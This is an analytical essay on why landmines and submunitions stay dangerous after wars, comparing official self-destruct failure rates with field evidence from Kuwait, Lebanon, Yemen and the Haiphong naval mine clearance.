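An army that lays a minefield benefits within hours or days, but the cost of clearing it comes years later, usually out of someone else's budget. In 2024 Bosnian institutions put at least 18.6 million convertible marks (roughly $10.5 million) into mine action, and teams destroyed 574 antipersonnel mines. That is about $18,000 per mine, before counting any donor's money, while a simple antipersonnel mine costs a few dollars to make. The comparison is a little unfair because the money also paid for administration and for surveys that released 15 km² of land, though laying mines is what makes such surveys necessary.

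The cost of clearing mines can fall on the country whose armies laid them, as it does in Bosnia. Taxpayers there are now paying for a decision in which they had no say. An officer trying to hold a hill in 1993 had good reason to ignore what clearing it would cost in 2024.

Some people want the mines to stay. The ICRC's *The Silent Menace* reports that in the late 1990s, after the war in Bosnia had officially ended, people there were still using mines to stop refugees from returning to their old communities and to protect private property.

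Mine clearance has to compete with other spending. Switzerland cut its funding for Bosnia sharply after 2023 and moved resources to Ukraine, and Germany's funding ended in March 2025. Norwegian People's Aid and MAG have announced that they will leave the country, according to Bosnia's Ministry of Civil Affairs. Countries with few mines left are not guaranteed help either. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor reports that only seven of the 12 Mine Ban Treaty members with less than 5 km² of contamination received international money for clearance in 2024.

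### The military case for an obstacle that lasts

Armies leave mines in place partly through neglect and partly because the mines are still useful. Mines push an attacker towards ground that the defender's artillery already covers. Antipersonnel mines laid among anti-vehicle mines slow the engineers who come to clear a path. Minefields also guard stretches of front that an army lacks the soldiers to watch, which frees troops for use elsewhere.

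Defenders of long-lived mines can also argue that a country with a stronger neighbour does not know when an attack will come. A minefield that expires after thirty days protects it only if soldiers lay a new one every month, perhaps under fire. A pressure mine needs no crew, power or radio link, so an enemy cannot jam it, and it works at night and in fog. The United States and South Korea have given the danger of a North Korean attack as their reason for staying out of the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all on or near Russia's border, began to leave it, citing national security and military necessity.

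Two ICRC officials, Tollefsen and Evans, argued in 2025 that antipersonnel mines have lost most of their military value. Drones, sensors and precision weapons can now deny ground to an enemy and, unlike minefields, shift as the fighting moves. Line charges and remote-controlled machines have made minefields faster and less dangerous to breach. Some newer anti-vehicle mines, such as the German DM 22, which attacks from the side of the road, do not need antipersonnel mines around them. On borders, sensor systems have worked year-round north of the 60th parallel, and marsh and soft ground already slow an invader. Tollefsen and Evans also reviewed Russian and Norwegian analyses of the first thousand days of the war in Ukraine and found no significant evidence that antipersonnel mines had brought a measurable advantage.

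Mines can also hurt the army that lays them. Australian troops laid an 11 km barrier minefield in Phuoc Tuy, in southern Vietnam, in 1967. By November 1971, M16 mines there had killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250, around a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war. Viet Cong fighters had dug up many of these mines and laid them again.

The Ukrainian evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Tollefsen and Evans point out, the analyses rarely separate antipersonnel from anti-vehicle mines. Hardly anyone has measured the effect, so the lack of a measured effect does not show that there is none. Unlike mines, sensors and drones also need operators, electricity and a working communications link. Armies keep laying mines, which suggests that commanders find them useful, though commanders do not pay for clearance.

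The ICRC's argument is strongest for an army with good surveillance and enough precision weapons, and weaker for a poor army with a long border. But even if the defenders of mines were entirely right, their case would justify mines only on a particular line while an attack across it is likely, not mines that keep working after the threat or the line has moved.

South Korea has many of those. Cho Jai-kook, who heads the Korea Campaign to Ban Landmines, estimates that 80% of the South's mines lie outside the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip between the two Koreas. Soldiers planted them after the war to guard American installations that have long since gone, Cho told Kuhn (2019), in *Hundreds of thousands of landmines remain from Korean War*. Cho wants those cleared and accepts that the country needs the other 20%. A campaigner's estimate may well be high, but the distinction is a fair one,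 and the South Korean army partly works by it. Since 1998 it has removed mines where they have no military use or could harm civilians, 69,531 of them by the count in Yang's *How Many Buried Landmines Are in Our Neighborhood?*

### Korea after the armistice

An armistice takes effect when commanders order their troops to stop firing, and the firing stops within hours. A pressure mine cannot receive that order, so someone has to walk into the field and lift it. In Korea, neither side has trusted the other enough to clear many mines since the armistice of 1953.

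Both Koreas laid many more mines in the DMZ after the armistice. They wanted to block an attack and, according to Yang, to keep their own soldiers from crossing to the other side. No peace treaty followed, so a minefield there still has the purpose it had in the 1950s.

In 2018 North and South Korea agreed to remove all mines from the Joint Security Area, the small enclave where their delegations meet, and the South found none on its side, according to Landmine Monitor's *Korea, Republic of*. By August 2019, only a few hundred of the roughly one million mines in South Korea had been removed since that diplomacy began.

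The North, by contrast, has laid about 960,000 mines along the border since 2024, according to a South Korean military estimate in The Korea Times' *N. Korea likely planted 960,000 land mines along inter-Korean border since 2024* (2026). That is almost fourteen times as many as the South has removed since 1998, by Yang's count. The estimate comes from the opposing army, so it is best treated as rough.

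On 21 September 2026 a blast injured three South Korean officers in the western DMZ, as The Korea Times' *Land mine explodes in DMZ during military operation* (2026) reported. They were clearing a route for an inspection by the United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice. The South found four North Korean antipersonnel mines in the area, two of which had exploded, and called them a violation of the armistice, according to Mine Action Review's *South Korea* (2026). The explosion happened on the South Korean side of the demarcation line.

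South Korean troops removed that minefield on 5 October in close coordination with the United Nations Command, Park Su-chan (2026) reported in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. North Korea threatened immediate military action if the clearance violated its territory by even a millimetre, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea DMZ* (2026). Clearing a mine there means sending soldiers up to a hostile border, which the other side can treat as a provocation, so on any given day the safest course for each army is to leave the mines alone.

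### Which causes engineering can remove

| Cause of persistence | What engineering can do about it |
|---|---|
| The fuze needs no power | Remove it, with a fuze that stops working when a battery runs out |
| The explosive outlasts the fuze | Remove it only if the mine destroys itself |
| A munition arms but does not explode | Make it rarer |
| Nobody recorded the position, or the record is wrong | Log the position automatically; someone must still keep the log and hand it over |
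| Floods and landslides move mines | Little, though an expired mine does less harm where it ends up |
| The army that laid the mines is gone | Let the mine expire without an order from anyone |
| Someone else pays for clearance | Nothing |
| A government wants the barrier to stay | Nothing |

Engineers can deal with most of the physical causes, at least in theory. They can also reduce the effects of some of the others. A mine that expires by itself becomes less dangerous even if its map is wrong or its army has dissolved, because nobody has to find it or command it.

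The last two rows of the table are political. Expiring mines would not have ended the standoff in Korea, since either side could have laid new ones. But each side would have had to decide to replace its mines, and send soldiers to do it, every time the old ones expired. A field of pressure mines stays dangerous even if nobody does anything. Armies also have to choose expiring mines, and an army that wants a permanent barrier has the least reason to.

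## Do self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms work?

Mines and submunitions designed to expire by themselves have worked very well on test ranges but less well in war. The best field evidence comes from Kuwait after 1991, Lebanon after 2006 and Yemen in 2015 and 2016. In each place, people found more leftover munitions than the official failure rates implied.

### How a scatterable mine times its own end

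American scatterable mines have an electronic clock and a battery. According to the army field manual excerpted in *Military Operations* (2002), an audit by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), a mine must receive two signals at launch before it will arm. One is usually physical, such as the spin of an artillery shell. The other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct clock. A delay then gives the mine time to come to rest and the aircraft or vehicle time to get away, and the mine tests its circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and blow up at once. The rest stay armed until a target sets them off or their self-destruct time runs out.

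Most of these mines have a setting of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Each mine explodes between 80% and 100% of the set time, so a field of four-hour mines starts to go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and none should remain at four hours.

If the clock fails, the back-up is the battery, which should go flat within 120 days. The most obvious fault the two devices could share is a dead battery, which stops the clock but also stops the mine from firing as designed.

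Faults that leave the mine able to fire are worse. In tests of the Gator, a family of mines that aircraft scatter from cluster bombs, one anti-vehicle mine did not explode when testers triggered it but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

### What the 1996 standard allows

The technical annex of Amended Protocol II requires that no more than 10% of activated antipersonnel mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the back-up self-deactivation feature included, no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. These limits apply to all scatterable antipersonnel mines and to hand-laid ones outside areas that soldiers have marked, fenced and kept under watch. They do not apply to anti-vehicle mines.

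For 10,000 activated mines, the limits work out as follows:

- Day 30: 10,000 × 10% = 1,000 mines may remain.
- Day 120: 10,000 × 0.1% = 10 mines may still function.
- Back-up: 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%, so self-deactivation may fail in only 1% of the mines that reach it.

A self-destruct timer that works 90% of the time and a battery that dies on schedule 99% of the time are together enough to reduce the share of mines left live to 0.1% (10% × 1%), provided the two fail independently.

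Suppose that 1% of the mines have a single fault that disables both, such as a damaged circuit that stops the clock and also lets the battery last for years. The result changes a great deal:

- Mines with the shared fault: 10,000 × 1% = 100 still function.
- All other mines: 9,900 × 10% × 1% ≈ 10 still function.
- Total: about 110 mines, or 1.1%, which is eleven times the limit.

A better clock or battery would hardly help, because 100 of the 110 failures come from the shared fault. However good the two devices are, a design can meet the limit only if fewer than one mine in a thousand has such a fault.

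The standard governs how manufacturers design and build the mines, so a bad result in the field is not in itself a breach. It also covers only activated mines, so one that lands without arming is excluded from both percentages, although a clearance team still has to deal with it. States could also delay compliance for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in 1998.

### American tests and the Kuwaiti desert

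The US Department of Defense gives failure rates far below the protocol's limits. It told GAO that self-destruction works in 99.99% of mines and self-deactivation in more than 99.999%. Its evidence was 14 years of proving-ground tests, in which none of almost 67,000 mines remained live. Multiplying the two failure rates gives about one live mine in a billion, again assuming that the devices fail independently. The tests partly support that assumption, because if 1% of American mines had a fault that disabled both devices, about 670 of the tested mines would have remained live.

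The army's field manual warns that 2–5% of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is 200 to 500 times the official rate. It says soldiers must treat any of these mines they find as unexploded ordnance.

The 1991 Gulf War was the largest combat use of these mines. American forces reported using 117,634, nearly all of them Gators. At the official failure rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. After the war, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American contractor, cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield for the Kuwaiti government, an area of about 3,100 km² around Al Jaber airbase. It reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines there.

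The Department of Defense called the data from the contractor, CMS, unreliable, and one discrepancy supports that criticism. CMS listed 746 RAAM mines, which are anti-vehicle mines delivered by artillery, but American forces had reported firing only 432. Either CMS misidentified some mines or the military's records were incomplete. GAO replied that the department had offered no better data and had used the same CMS figures in its own study. The department's project manager for mines had also visited the operation and thought it recorded mines thoroughly.

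The main finding holds without the disputed RAAM count. The contractor found 1,046 Gator mines, even though many Gators had fallen outside its sector. That is 0.9% of all the Gators dropped in the war, about ninety times the official rate. For antipersonnel Gators alone, the share is 3.1% (841 of 27,535).

The 99.99% figure could not be right even if American forces had used many thousands more mines than they reported, as several of the department's experts suggested they might have. At that rate, it would take almost 20 million mines to leave 1,977 behind, and the entire American stockpile in 1990 was smaller than that. American forces had taken about 2 million self-destructing mines to the region. If they had used every one, the failure rate would still have been 0.1%, ten times the official rate.

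A better explanation is that the two sides were counting different things. In Gator tests, 97% of the anti-vehicle mines and 95% of the antipersonnel mines that survived landing went on to arm. The electronic arming signal also starts the self-destruct timer, so even a perfect self-destruct mechanism would not remove a mine that never received the signal. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gators dropped in 1991 would have been left unarmed on the ground. The 99.99% may therefore be close to the truth for mines that armed on a test range, but it is the wrong number for estimating how many mines a war will leave.

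An unarmed or expired mine may still be dangerous. Former CMS staff told GAO that they had seen what they took to be Gators explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, when the batteries should have been dead for many months. They guessed that desert heat was responsible. These are recollections, and no one examined the mines, but the incidents would fit a deactivated mine whose explosive parts had become unstable.

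Tests since the war have also found higher failure rates than the official ones. An army study of July 2000 put the failure rate of RAAM mines at more than 7% with short-duration fuzes and more than 10% with long-duration ones. In a test of the Volcano, a system that scatters mines from vehicles or helicopters, 66 of 564 mines failed. The failures included 24 mines that had not armed, six that exploded early and one that exploded late. Only one, about 0.2% of the mines tested, was a dud that testers judged capable of exploding. A high failure rate can therefore coincide with a small number of live mines, so a single percentage can overstate or understate the danger.

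The military did not count on the mines always self-destructing on time. Bomb disposal teams were to wait 22 days before dealing with Gators, the longest timer setting plus a 50 percent safety margin. Some commanders avoided scatterable mines for fear of killing their own troops. One reason was that the air force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting them, and ground units later found themselves inside minefields they knew nothing about, including when the mines would self-destruct.

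### The M85 in Lebanon

Self-destruction is harder to achieve in submunitions than in mines, because most submunitions have no battery and the whole sequence has to finish within seconds. Israel Military Industries developed the M85, a 290-gram bomblet fired in artillery shells, to fail less often than older American types. States that stockpiled it claimed a failure rate below 1%. When British forces fired 102,802 of them in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a rate of 0.74%.

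The bomblet arms in flight. A ribbon slows it and unscrews the firing pin, and the spin throws a small slide across the fuze. The slide lines up the detonator and lights a pyrotechnic delay, a slow-burning charge that is the self-destruct device. Impact should fire the detonator. If it doesn't, the delay should fire the same detonator a few seconds later. A jammed slide or a bad detonator therefore disables both mechanisms, which is a real example of the shared fault in the earlier calculation.

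In King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, a bomb disposal expert, a Norwegian defence scientist and an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid measured what the M85 did in southern Lebanon in the war of 2006. Israel had not released its firing data, so they worked out how many bomblets had landed. Each shell leaves an empty casing and a separate base element, and each carries 49 bomblets. The team counted the shell parts, multiplied by 49 and compared the result with the duds that deminers had removed. It left out shells that had not opened properly. Three sites gave firm results:

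| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | at most 4 | 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, 42 of the 392 bomblets were duds, or 10.7%. The sample is small, and it is biased because deminers only hear about places where something failed to explode. But the bias cannot explain the result. At a failure rate of 1%, the three shells at CBU 805 would have left one or two duds, but they left 17. The conditions also favoured the weapon, because the stock was well kept, the crews were professional and mostly not under fire, and the ground was largely hard. If King and colleagues had included the badly opened shells at CBU 601 Alpha, the rate for that site would have been 25%.

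Norwegian tests of the M85 in 2006 show why the self-destruct device added so little. Testers fired 9,408 bomblets at flat, hard gravel, and 104 became duds, a rate of 1.11%. The impact fuze nearly always works on hard ground, so only 35 bomblets depended on the self-destruct device, which worked in 26 and failed in nine. Without it there would have been 130 duds, a rate of 1.38%. The other 95 duds had never armed, so even a perfect self-destruct device would have left a failure rate of 1.01%.

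In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that opened normally had armed fully, and both mechanisms had failed in them. The other half had not armed. If the overall dud rate was around 10%, flawless self-destruction would still have left a dud rate of about 5%.

Some manufacturers and governments argue that unarmed duds are not dangerous, so some sources give the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of only 0.06%. But when Norwegian researchers put unarmed duds from the test range into concrete mixers to imitate rough handling, 19.4% of the M85s exploded, according to Norwegian People's Aid. A concrete mixer handles duds more roughly than most farmers would, but not obviously more roughly than a plough or a scrap dealer's truck. The self-destruct device also makes some duds harder to deal with. Technicians can neutralize an armed older American bomblet by pushing its slide back to the safe position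 by hand, but the M85's mechanism prevents this.

The M85 failed less often than the older American types in the same war. The United Nations mine action centre in southern Lebanon thought 25% was a realistic failure rate for all submunitions there, most of which were American and had no self-destruct device. King and colleagues could not say how much of the difference came from the self-destruct device, since the M85 was also newer and better made.

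Soft ground, vegetation, wind, old stock, tired crews and temperature can all make tests poor predictors of performance in the field. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reports a 23% submunition failure rate in tests of rockets cooled to about −32 °C. Averaging results can also hide a problem. When British M85s failed at 2.3% in a 2005 trial, the defence ministry combined this with older acceptance tests at 0.74% and reported 1.9%.

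### Ukraine and the return of the 1% claim

The war in Ukraine has not yet produced a measurement like the Lebanese one. To calculate a failure rate, a survey team has to know how many munitions landed in an area, which it rarely can on a front where both armies fire every day. Russian forces have scattered the POM-3, an antipersonnel mine that detects footsteps through the ground and has a self-destruct timer. Ukrainian technicians found some in the Kharkiv region in March 2022 that had not deployed properly. Such finds show that a modern mine can still fail to arm, but not how often this happens.

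The cluster shells that the United States began sending to Ukraine in 2023 contain older submunitions that do not self-destruct. The US government said it was choosing shells with a failure rate of no more than 2.35%. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, from the charity Norwegian People's Aid, put the rate for such submunitions at 20% or more, judging by the charity's clearance work. A US Army study in 2000 had found a rate of more than 14% for the same family. The official figure is for selected batches, so the other figures do not necessarily contradict it, but the clearance record is a reason to expect a rate at the higher end.

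Some governments have revived the argument that newer submunitions can be made reliable enough. After Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions, Norwegian People's Aid republished the M85 study. It rejected the idea that any submunition could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat, and added that even 1% would be too high. Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, and a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds.

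### Why the cluster munition ban exempts some sensor-fuzed weapons

King and colleagues finished their study in time for the negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Several governments had wanted to exempt all submunitions with self-destruct devices, or all those below a fixed failure rate, but the negotiators adopted neither exemption. France had such a submunition, the F1 "Ogre", and withdrew it from operational service in connection with signing the convention, according to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009).

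The convention does exempt a small class of weapons with sensor-fuzed submunitions. To qualify, a weapon must meet five conditions, which the treaty presents as a way to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". None of them is a failure rate. An inspector can check most of them by looking at the weapon and its drawings. The M85 fails every one:

| Condition for exemption | An M85 shell | What the condition guards against |
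|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 49 | Many duds even at a low failure rate |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 0.29 kg | Small duds that branches catch and children pick up |
| Each detects and engages a single target | Explodes wherever it lands | Explosions spread over a whole area |
| Electronic self-destruction | A burning delay | Pyrotechnic parts that age badly |
| Electronic self-deactivation | None | Duds that stay able to fire as designed |

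The limit on the number of submunitions probably accounts for most of the reduction in duds. The German SMArt 155 shell, which qualifies for the exemption, carries two submunitions. If 10% of them failed, a hundred shells would leave about 20 duds, while a hundred M85 shells, with 49 submunitions each, would leave 490 at the same rate. The exemption can therefore reduce contamination even if the failure rate is not very low. A very low rate would be hard to confirm, because King and colleagues point out that firing enough sensor-fuzed weapons to prove their reliability would be prohibitively expensive.

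The war in Yemen gives some idea of how such electronics perform in combat. The American CBU-105 bomb releases ten canisters, each with four sensor-fuzed warheads that the maker, Textron, called "skeet". Textron advertised two redundant self-destruct modes and a timed self-deactivation "leaving a clean battlefield", as quoted by Truthout. The convention bans the weapon because it carries forty warheads and the exemption allows at most nine, although it appeared to have escaped the ban when the convention took effect in 2010, according to The World (2015).

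The Saudi-led coalition used CBU-105s against Houthi forces in Yemen from 2015. The United States had sold them under a rule that no more than 1% of the submunitions, called skeet, could remain unexploded after arming. Human Rights Watch (2016) published photographs from two attacks showing canisters with skeet still attached. At a fort in Sanhan, near the capital, a guard reported at least 20 unexploded skeet, and a photographer later counted 11 canisters. Eleven canisters must have come from at least two bombs, which together carry 80 skeet, so if only two were dropped, at least a quarter of the skeet failed. A 1% failure rate would produce 20 duds only if the coalition had dropped about fifty bombs on the fort.

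A resident of al-Amar, in the north, described about 40 parachutes, then about 15 small explosions over the next two hours. If that account is accurate, warheads were still exploding long after the manufacturer's devices should have destroyed or disabled them.

By May, Human Rights Watch (2016) had documented a third such attack, at a cement works in Amran. Workers there photographed one canister with all four skeet attached, two more with two skeet each, and a loose unexploded skeet on the ground.

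This evidence cannot give a failure rate, because Human Rights Watch had no way of knowing how many bombs had fallen and photographers have no reason to picture the ones that worked. The sources may also be biased, since Human Rights Watch campaigns for the ban and the guard at Sanhan belonged to a force allied with one side in the war. Still, photographs of several canisters that did not release their warheads are good evidence that electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation are not enough to keep a battlefield free of unexploded weapons. A skeet that never leaves its canister has probably not armed, so it may not count against the American 1% limit, which applies only "after arming", just as an unarmed mine does not count under Amended Protocol II.

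The Yemeni evidence weakens the case for the exemption's two electronic conditions but not for its limit on the number of submunitions in each munition. If a quarter of SMArt submunitions failed, each shell would leave only half a dud on average. But ten thousand such shells would leave 5,000 duds, and the convention sets no limit on how many an army may fire.

### The argument over "smart" mines

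The Mine Ban Treaty makes no exception for mines that expire, and the United States has not joined it. In February 2004 the Bush administration announced that American forces would stop using long-lived mines of every kind after 2010, but would keep mines that destroy or deactivate themselves.

In *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004), Human Rights Watch accepted that smart mines may be safer than other mines but objected that they still threaten civilians. It argued that 2–5% of self-destruct mechanisms fail and that up to 10% of the mines do not arm properly. Aircraft and artillery scatter the mines in large numbers, armies do not have to fence or mark the area, and people can encounter live mines for up to 19 weeks. Deminers also have to treat every mine they find as live. Clearance would be less dangerous than for other mines, but at least as slow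 and costly.

American officials replied that long-lived mines cause the harm. They said that their self-destructing mines had passed rigorous tests and had never failed to destroy themselves or become inert within the set time. They also pointed out that their policy covered long-lived anti-vehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover. These mines can close a country's roads for years, as they had in Angola. On this view, giving up all long-lived mines would do more for civilians than giving up only antipersonnel mines.

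We can roughly compare the danger of expiring and long-lived mines by counting *live mine-years*, the number of dangerous mines multiplied by the years they stay dangerous. The table counts them for a field of 10,000 mines over 30 years. It assumes that pressure mines work for all 30 years, which overstates their danger because many decay. It also assumes that all 10,000 expiring mines stay live for 30 days and 1,000 of them until day 120.

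| Field of 10,000 mines | Dangerous after day 120 | Live mine-years | Compared with pressure mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mines that never expire | 10,000 | 300,000 | 100% |
| Expiring mines that just meet the 1996 limits | 10 | about 1,400 | 0.5% |
| The same, with a shared fault in 1% of mines | 110 | about 4,400 | 1.5% |
| 5% remain, and every one stays dangerous | 500 | about 16,000 | 5% |

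The last row uses the worst figure in the army manual's range and assumes that no battery ever dies, which is much more pessimistic than the evidence supports. Even under these assumptions, the danger falls by about 95%. The American claim that expiry sharply reduces harm is right, although field results do not match the failure rates officials cited for it.

Human Rights Watch is right that expiry does little to cut the cost of clearance, most of which goes on searching. Mines that destroy themselves also scatter metal fragments, each of which can set off a detector. Working deminers seem to accept this and still favor self-destruct mechanisms. In an online discussion among them, Robin (2020), in *it doesn't matter whether mines last weeks or decades?*, thought every deminer would prefer smart mines to dumb ones, even if some fail. Bob Keeley, another participant, agreed that self-destruct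 mechanisms are better in principle, but said they leave just as much ground to search. Scattered mines do lie on the surface, where teams can sometimes see them, though in Kuwait blowing sand buried many.

The strongest argument against expiring mines is that armies may use many more of them. Under the harshest assumptions in the table, a field of expiring mines would need about nineteen times as many mines to be as dangerous as a field of pressure mines. A difference that large is conceivable, because aircraft can scatter as many mines in one sortie as engineers could lay by hand in days, and a commander who expects the mines to expire has less reason to limit their number. American forces used almost 118,000 expiring mines in the few weeks of the Gulf War. When GAO asked what effect these mines had on the enemy, the Department of Defense could not provide evidence that they had caused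 any casualties or destroyed any vehicles.

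## What happened to naval mines that carried sensors and clocks?

Navies used mines with target sensors and timers decades before armies scattered similar weapons on land. The American mines that closed the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong in 1972 are the best test of such timers. American aircraft dropped about 11,000 mines on North Vietnam's waterways, and all of them had expired by the time the clearance operation ended in July 1973. The United States still needed six months and a large fleet to show that the water was safe.

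### The one-hour rule of 1907

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 broke loose and drifted along the coast of neutral China. China's delegates told the 1907 peace conference in The Hague that these mines had killed five or six hundred people. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, the first treaty on naval mines. Its first article forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them loses control of them, and it requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break free (text from the US State Department's Office of the Historian).

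A simple switch can disarm an anchored mine that breaks loose, as this rule requires. The pull of the cable holds the switch closed, and when the cable breaks, a spring opens the switch and cuts the firing circuit. But the spring has to work after months or years in salt water. If rust stops it from opening the switch, the mine drifts while still live.

The convention had almost no force as binding law in either world war. It applied only if every country in the war had joined it, and Russia, which was at war from August 1914, is not on the list of signatories in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*. A US Naval War College study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907.

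The wording also left large gaps. It covers only mines that explode on contact, which excludes the magnetic mines Germany began laying in British waters in 1939, since a ship can set those off without touching them. Even for contact mines, the one-hour limit applies only to those without an anchor. Mines that stay anchored have no fixed limit, because the parties promised only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time.

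The same study finds the convention nevertheless influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval war by lawyers and naval officers, extends the rule to mines in general. It says a mine must neutralize itself when it comes loose or when its user otherwise loses control of it. The meaning of "control" here is unclear. Nobody can recall or redirect a magnetic mine once an aircraft has dropped it, so on a strict reading the rule would forbid most modern mines, a result no major navy accepts.

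### Sensors, counters and clocks

By the 1970s a naval mine could combine several automatic functions:

| Function | What it does | Effect on clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Target sensor | Fires the mine only on a magnetic field, sound or pressure change typical of a ship | A sweep has to imitate a ship |
| Ship counter | Lets a set number of ships pass before the mine fires | A sweep has to pass at least that many times |
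| Arming delay | Keeps the mine inactive for a set time after laying | A sweep during the delay achieves nothing |
| Self-neutralization timer (navies say "sterilization") | Disables the mine after a set time | The mine is safe to sail over but stays on the seabed |
| Self-destruct timer | Explodes the mine after a set time | Nothing remains to clear, if it works |

Ship counters and arming delays make it very hard to prove that a channel is safe. If a mine's counter is set to 30, a sweeper can pass over it 29 times without an explosion, and the next vessel, perhaps a loaded tanker, will set it off. Lieutenant McCoy, who wrote the sweeping instructions for the Haiphong clearance, explained the problem in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Mine Countermeasures* (1975). Crews have to keep sweeping long after the last explosion, and they work out statistically how many passes are enough. These calculations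 are fairly accurate when the navy knows the mine's type and settings, but they are educated guesses when the enemy mine is unknown.

The sensors can also set off mines by mistake. In August 1972 American airmen saw some two dozen magnetic mines explode off the North Vietnamese coast within about thirty seconds, with no ship nearby. The US Navy concluded that a solar storm had disturbed the earth's magnetic field enough to set them off.

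### Haiphong, 1972 and 1973

In May 1972 carrier aircraft dropped 36 Mark 52 mines, each weighing 1,000 pounds, into the approaches to Haiphong, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*. Most of North Vietnam's imported war supplies came through the port. According to Navy Times' *Inside America's daring plan to mine Haiphong Harbor* (2020), the mines were set to arm after three days so that foreign ships could leave. Even so, 27 merchant ships from the Soviet bloc and China stayed in port for the rest of the year rather than risk the passage. Over the following months aircraft dropped thousands more mines, many of them Mark 36 Destructors, 500-pound bombs converted into magnetic mines.

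A timer does not protect people while the mine is meant to be live. In July 1972 two Mark 36 mines exploded beside the American destroyer USS *Warrington* and damaged it so badly that the navy scrapped it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-074-1* (2022) reports speculation that a pilot had jettisoned the mines without telling anyone. Another account blames the ship for ignoring a warning. About two weeks later another American destroyer, USS *Hollister*, set off two more mines and suffered much less damage.

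The length of the shut-off timers is not well documented, but the dates of the mining and clearance limit how long they could have run. Aircraft laid the last mines in early 1973, and McCoy reports that every mine had destroyed or neutralized itself by the end of the clearance in July. The timers on the last mines therefore ran for at most a little over six months. Those on the first mines could have run longer, up to about fourteen months.

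In a protocol to the Paris peace agreement of January 1973, the United States promised to neutralize the mines. Its clearance operation, End Sweep, began on 6 February and over the next six months used 47 ships, along with 31 helicopters that towed sweeping gear. Much of the water was less than thirty feet deep, and McCoy thought sending surface ships to sweep the sensitive Mark 36 there would have been suicidal. Only one mine is known to have exploded during the operation, on 9 March, according to Wikipedia's *Operation End Sweep*.

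Sweeping still made sense even though the mines were expiring, because the most recent ones were only weeks old when the operation began and some were probably still live. Timers can also fail, and a mine that fails to explode is still a 500-pound bomb. A declassified CIA document shows that American advisers expected to help the North Vietnamese dispose of dud Mark 36s even in areas that crews had already swept.

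Shipowners also needed proof that the Haiphong channel was clear. The US Navy took a decommissioned tank landing ship, filled its buoyant spaces with polyurethane foam to keep it afloat after an explosion, and sent it up the channel to set off any remaining mines. A volunteer crew made eight passages without an explosion. Eight passages could not have ruled out a mine set to let many ships pass before exploding, but the Americans knew how they had set their own mines.

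Washington also used clearance as a bargaining tool. It suspended End Sweep from 17 April to 18 June because, it said, Hanoi was not keeping its side of the Paris agreement. The timers in the mines kept running during the suspension, since a government cannot delay their expiry once the mines are laid.

McCoy, who planned the work, estimated that without the timers End Sweep would have taken years instead of months, with hundreds of passes over each minefield and probably heavy losses of equipment and people. The way ship counters work supports this estimate, because a mine that ignores a set number of ships has to be swept repeatedly. McCoy also warned against treating End Sweep as proof that the navy could clear minefields, since the mines had expired on their own.

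This result is better than any recorded in the field for self-destructing land mines, but it isn't quite comparable. Nobody searched the seabed off North Vietnam mine by mine, as deminers did in Kuwait, so some expired or dud mines may have remained there unnoticed. Clearance also has to be more thorough on land, because farmers have to dig where a mine lies, while ships only need to pass over it safely.

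### Japan after 1945, and the mines still in the Baltic

American aircraft laid about 12,000 mines around Japan in the last months of the Second World War. Japanese crews began clearing them as soon as the war ended, but Lloyd's of London and other insurers refused to cover ships sailing to or from Japan until a technically competent body certified the harbours free of mines. The US Navy therefore carried out a second sweep in 1947 and 1948, according to MRFA's *The Long Tao Sweepers* (2005), a veterans' newsletter based partly on interviews with people involved. The insurers needed assurance about Japan's own anchored mines as well as the American ones.

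Navies around the Baltic and the North Sea still find and blow up mines from both world wars. Many are anchored contact mines with lead horns, each containing a glass tube of acid. When a hull bends a horn, the glass breaks and the acid flows into a battery cell, which then produces the current that fires the mine. The cell cannot run down beforehand because it produces no current without the acid. The batteries of Second World War magnetic mines died long ago, but each mine may still hold hundreds of kilograms of explosive.

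### Drifting mines in the Black Sea

Weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, drifting mines appeared near the Bosporus and off Romania. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. A joint mine-clearing group that Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria formed in 2024 has neutralized more than 150 drifting mines on major trade routes, with the Turkish navy responsible for most of them, according to InternetUA's *Туреччина, Болгарія та Румунія розширять протимінний захист в Чорному морі* (2026).

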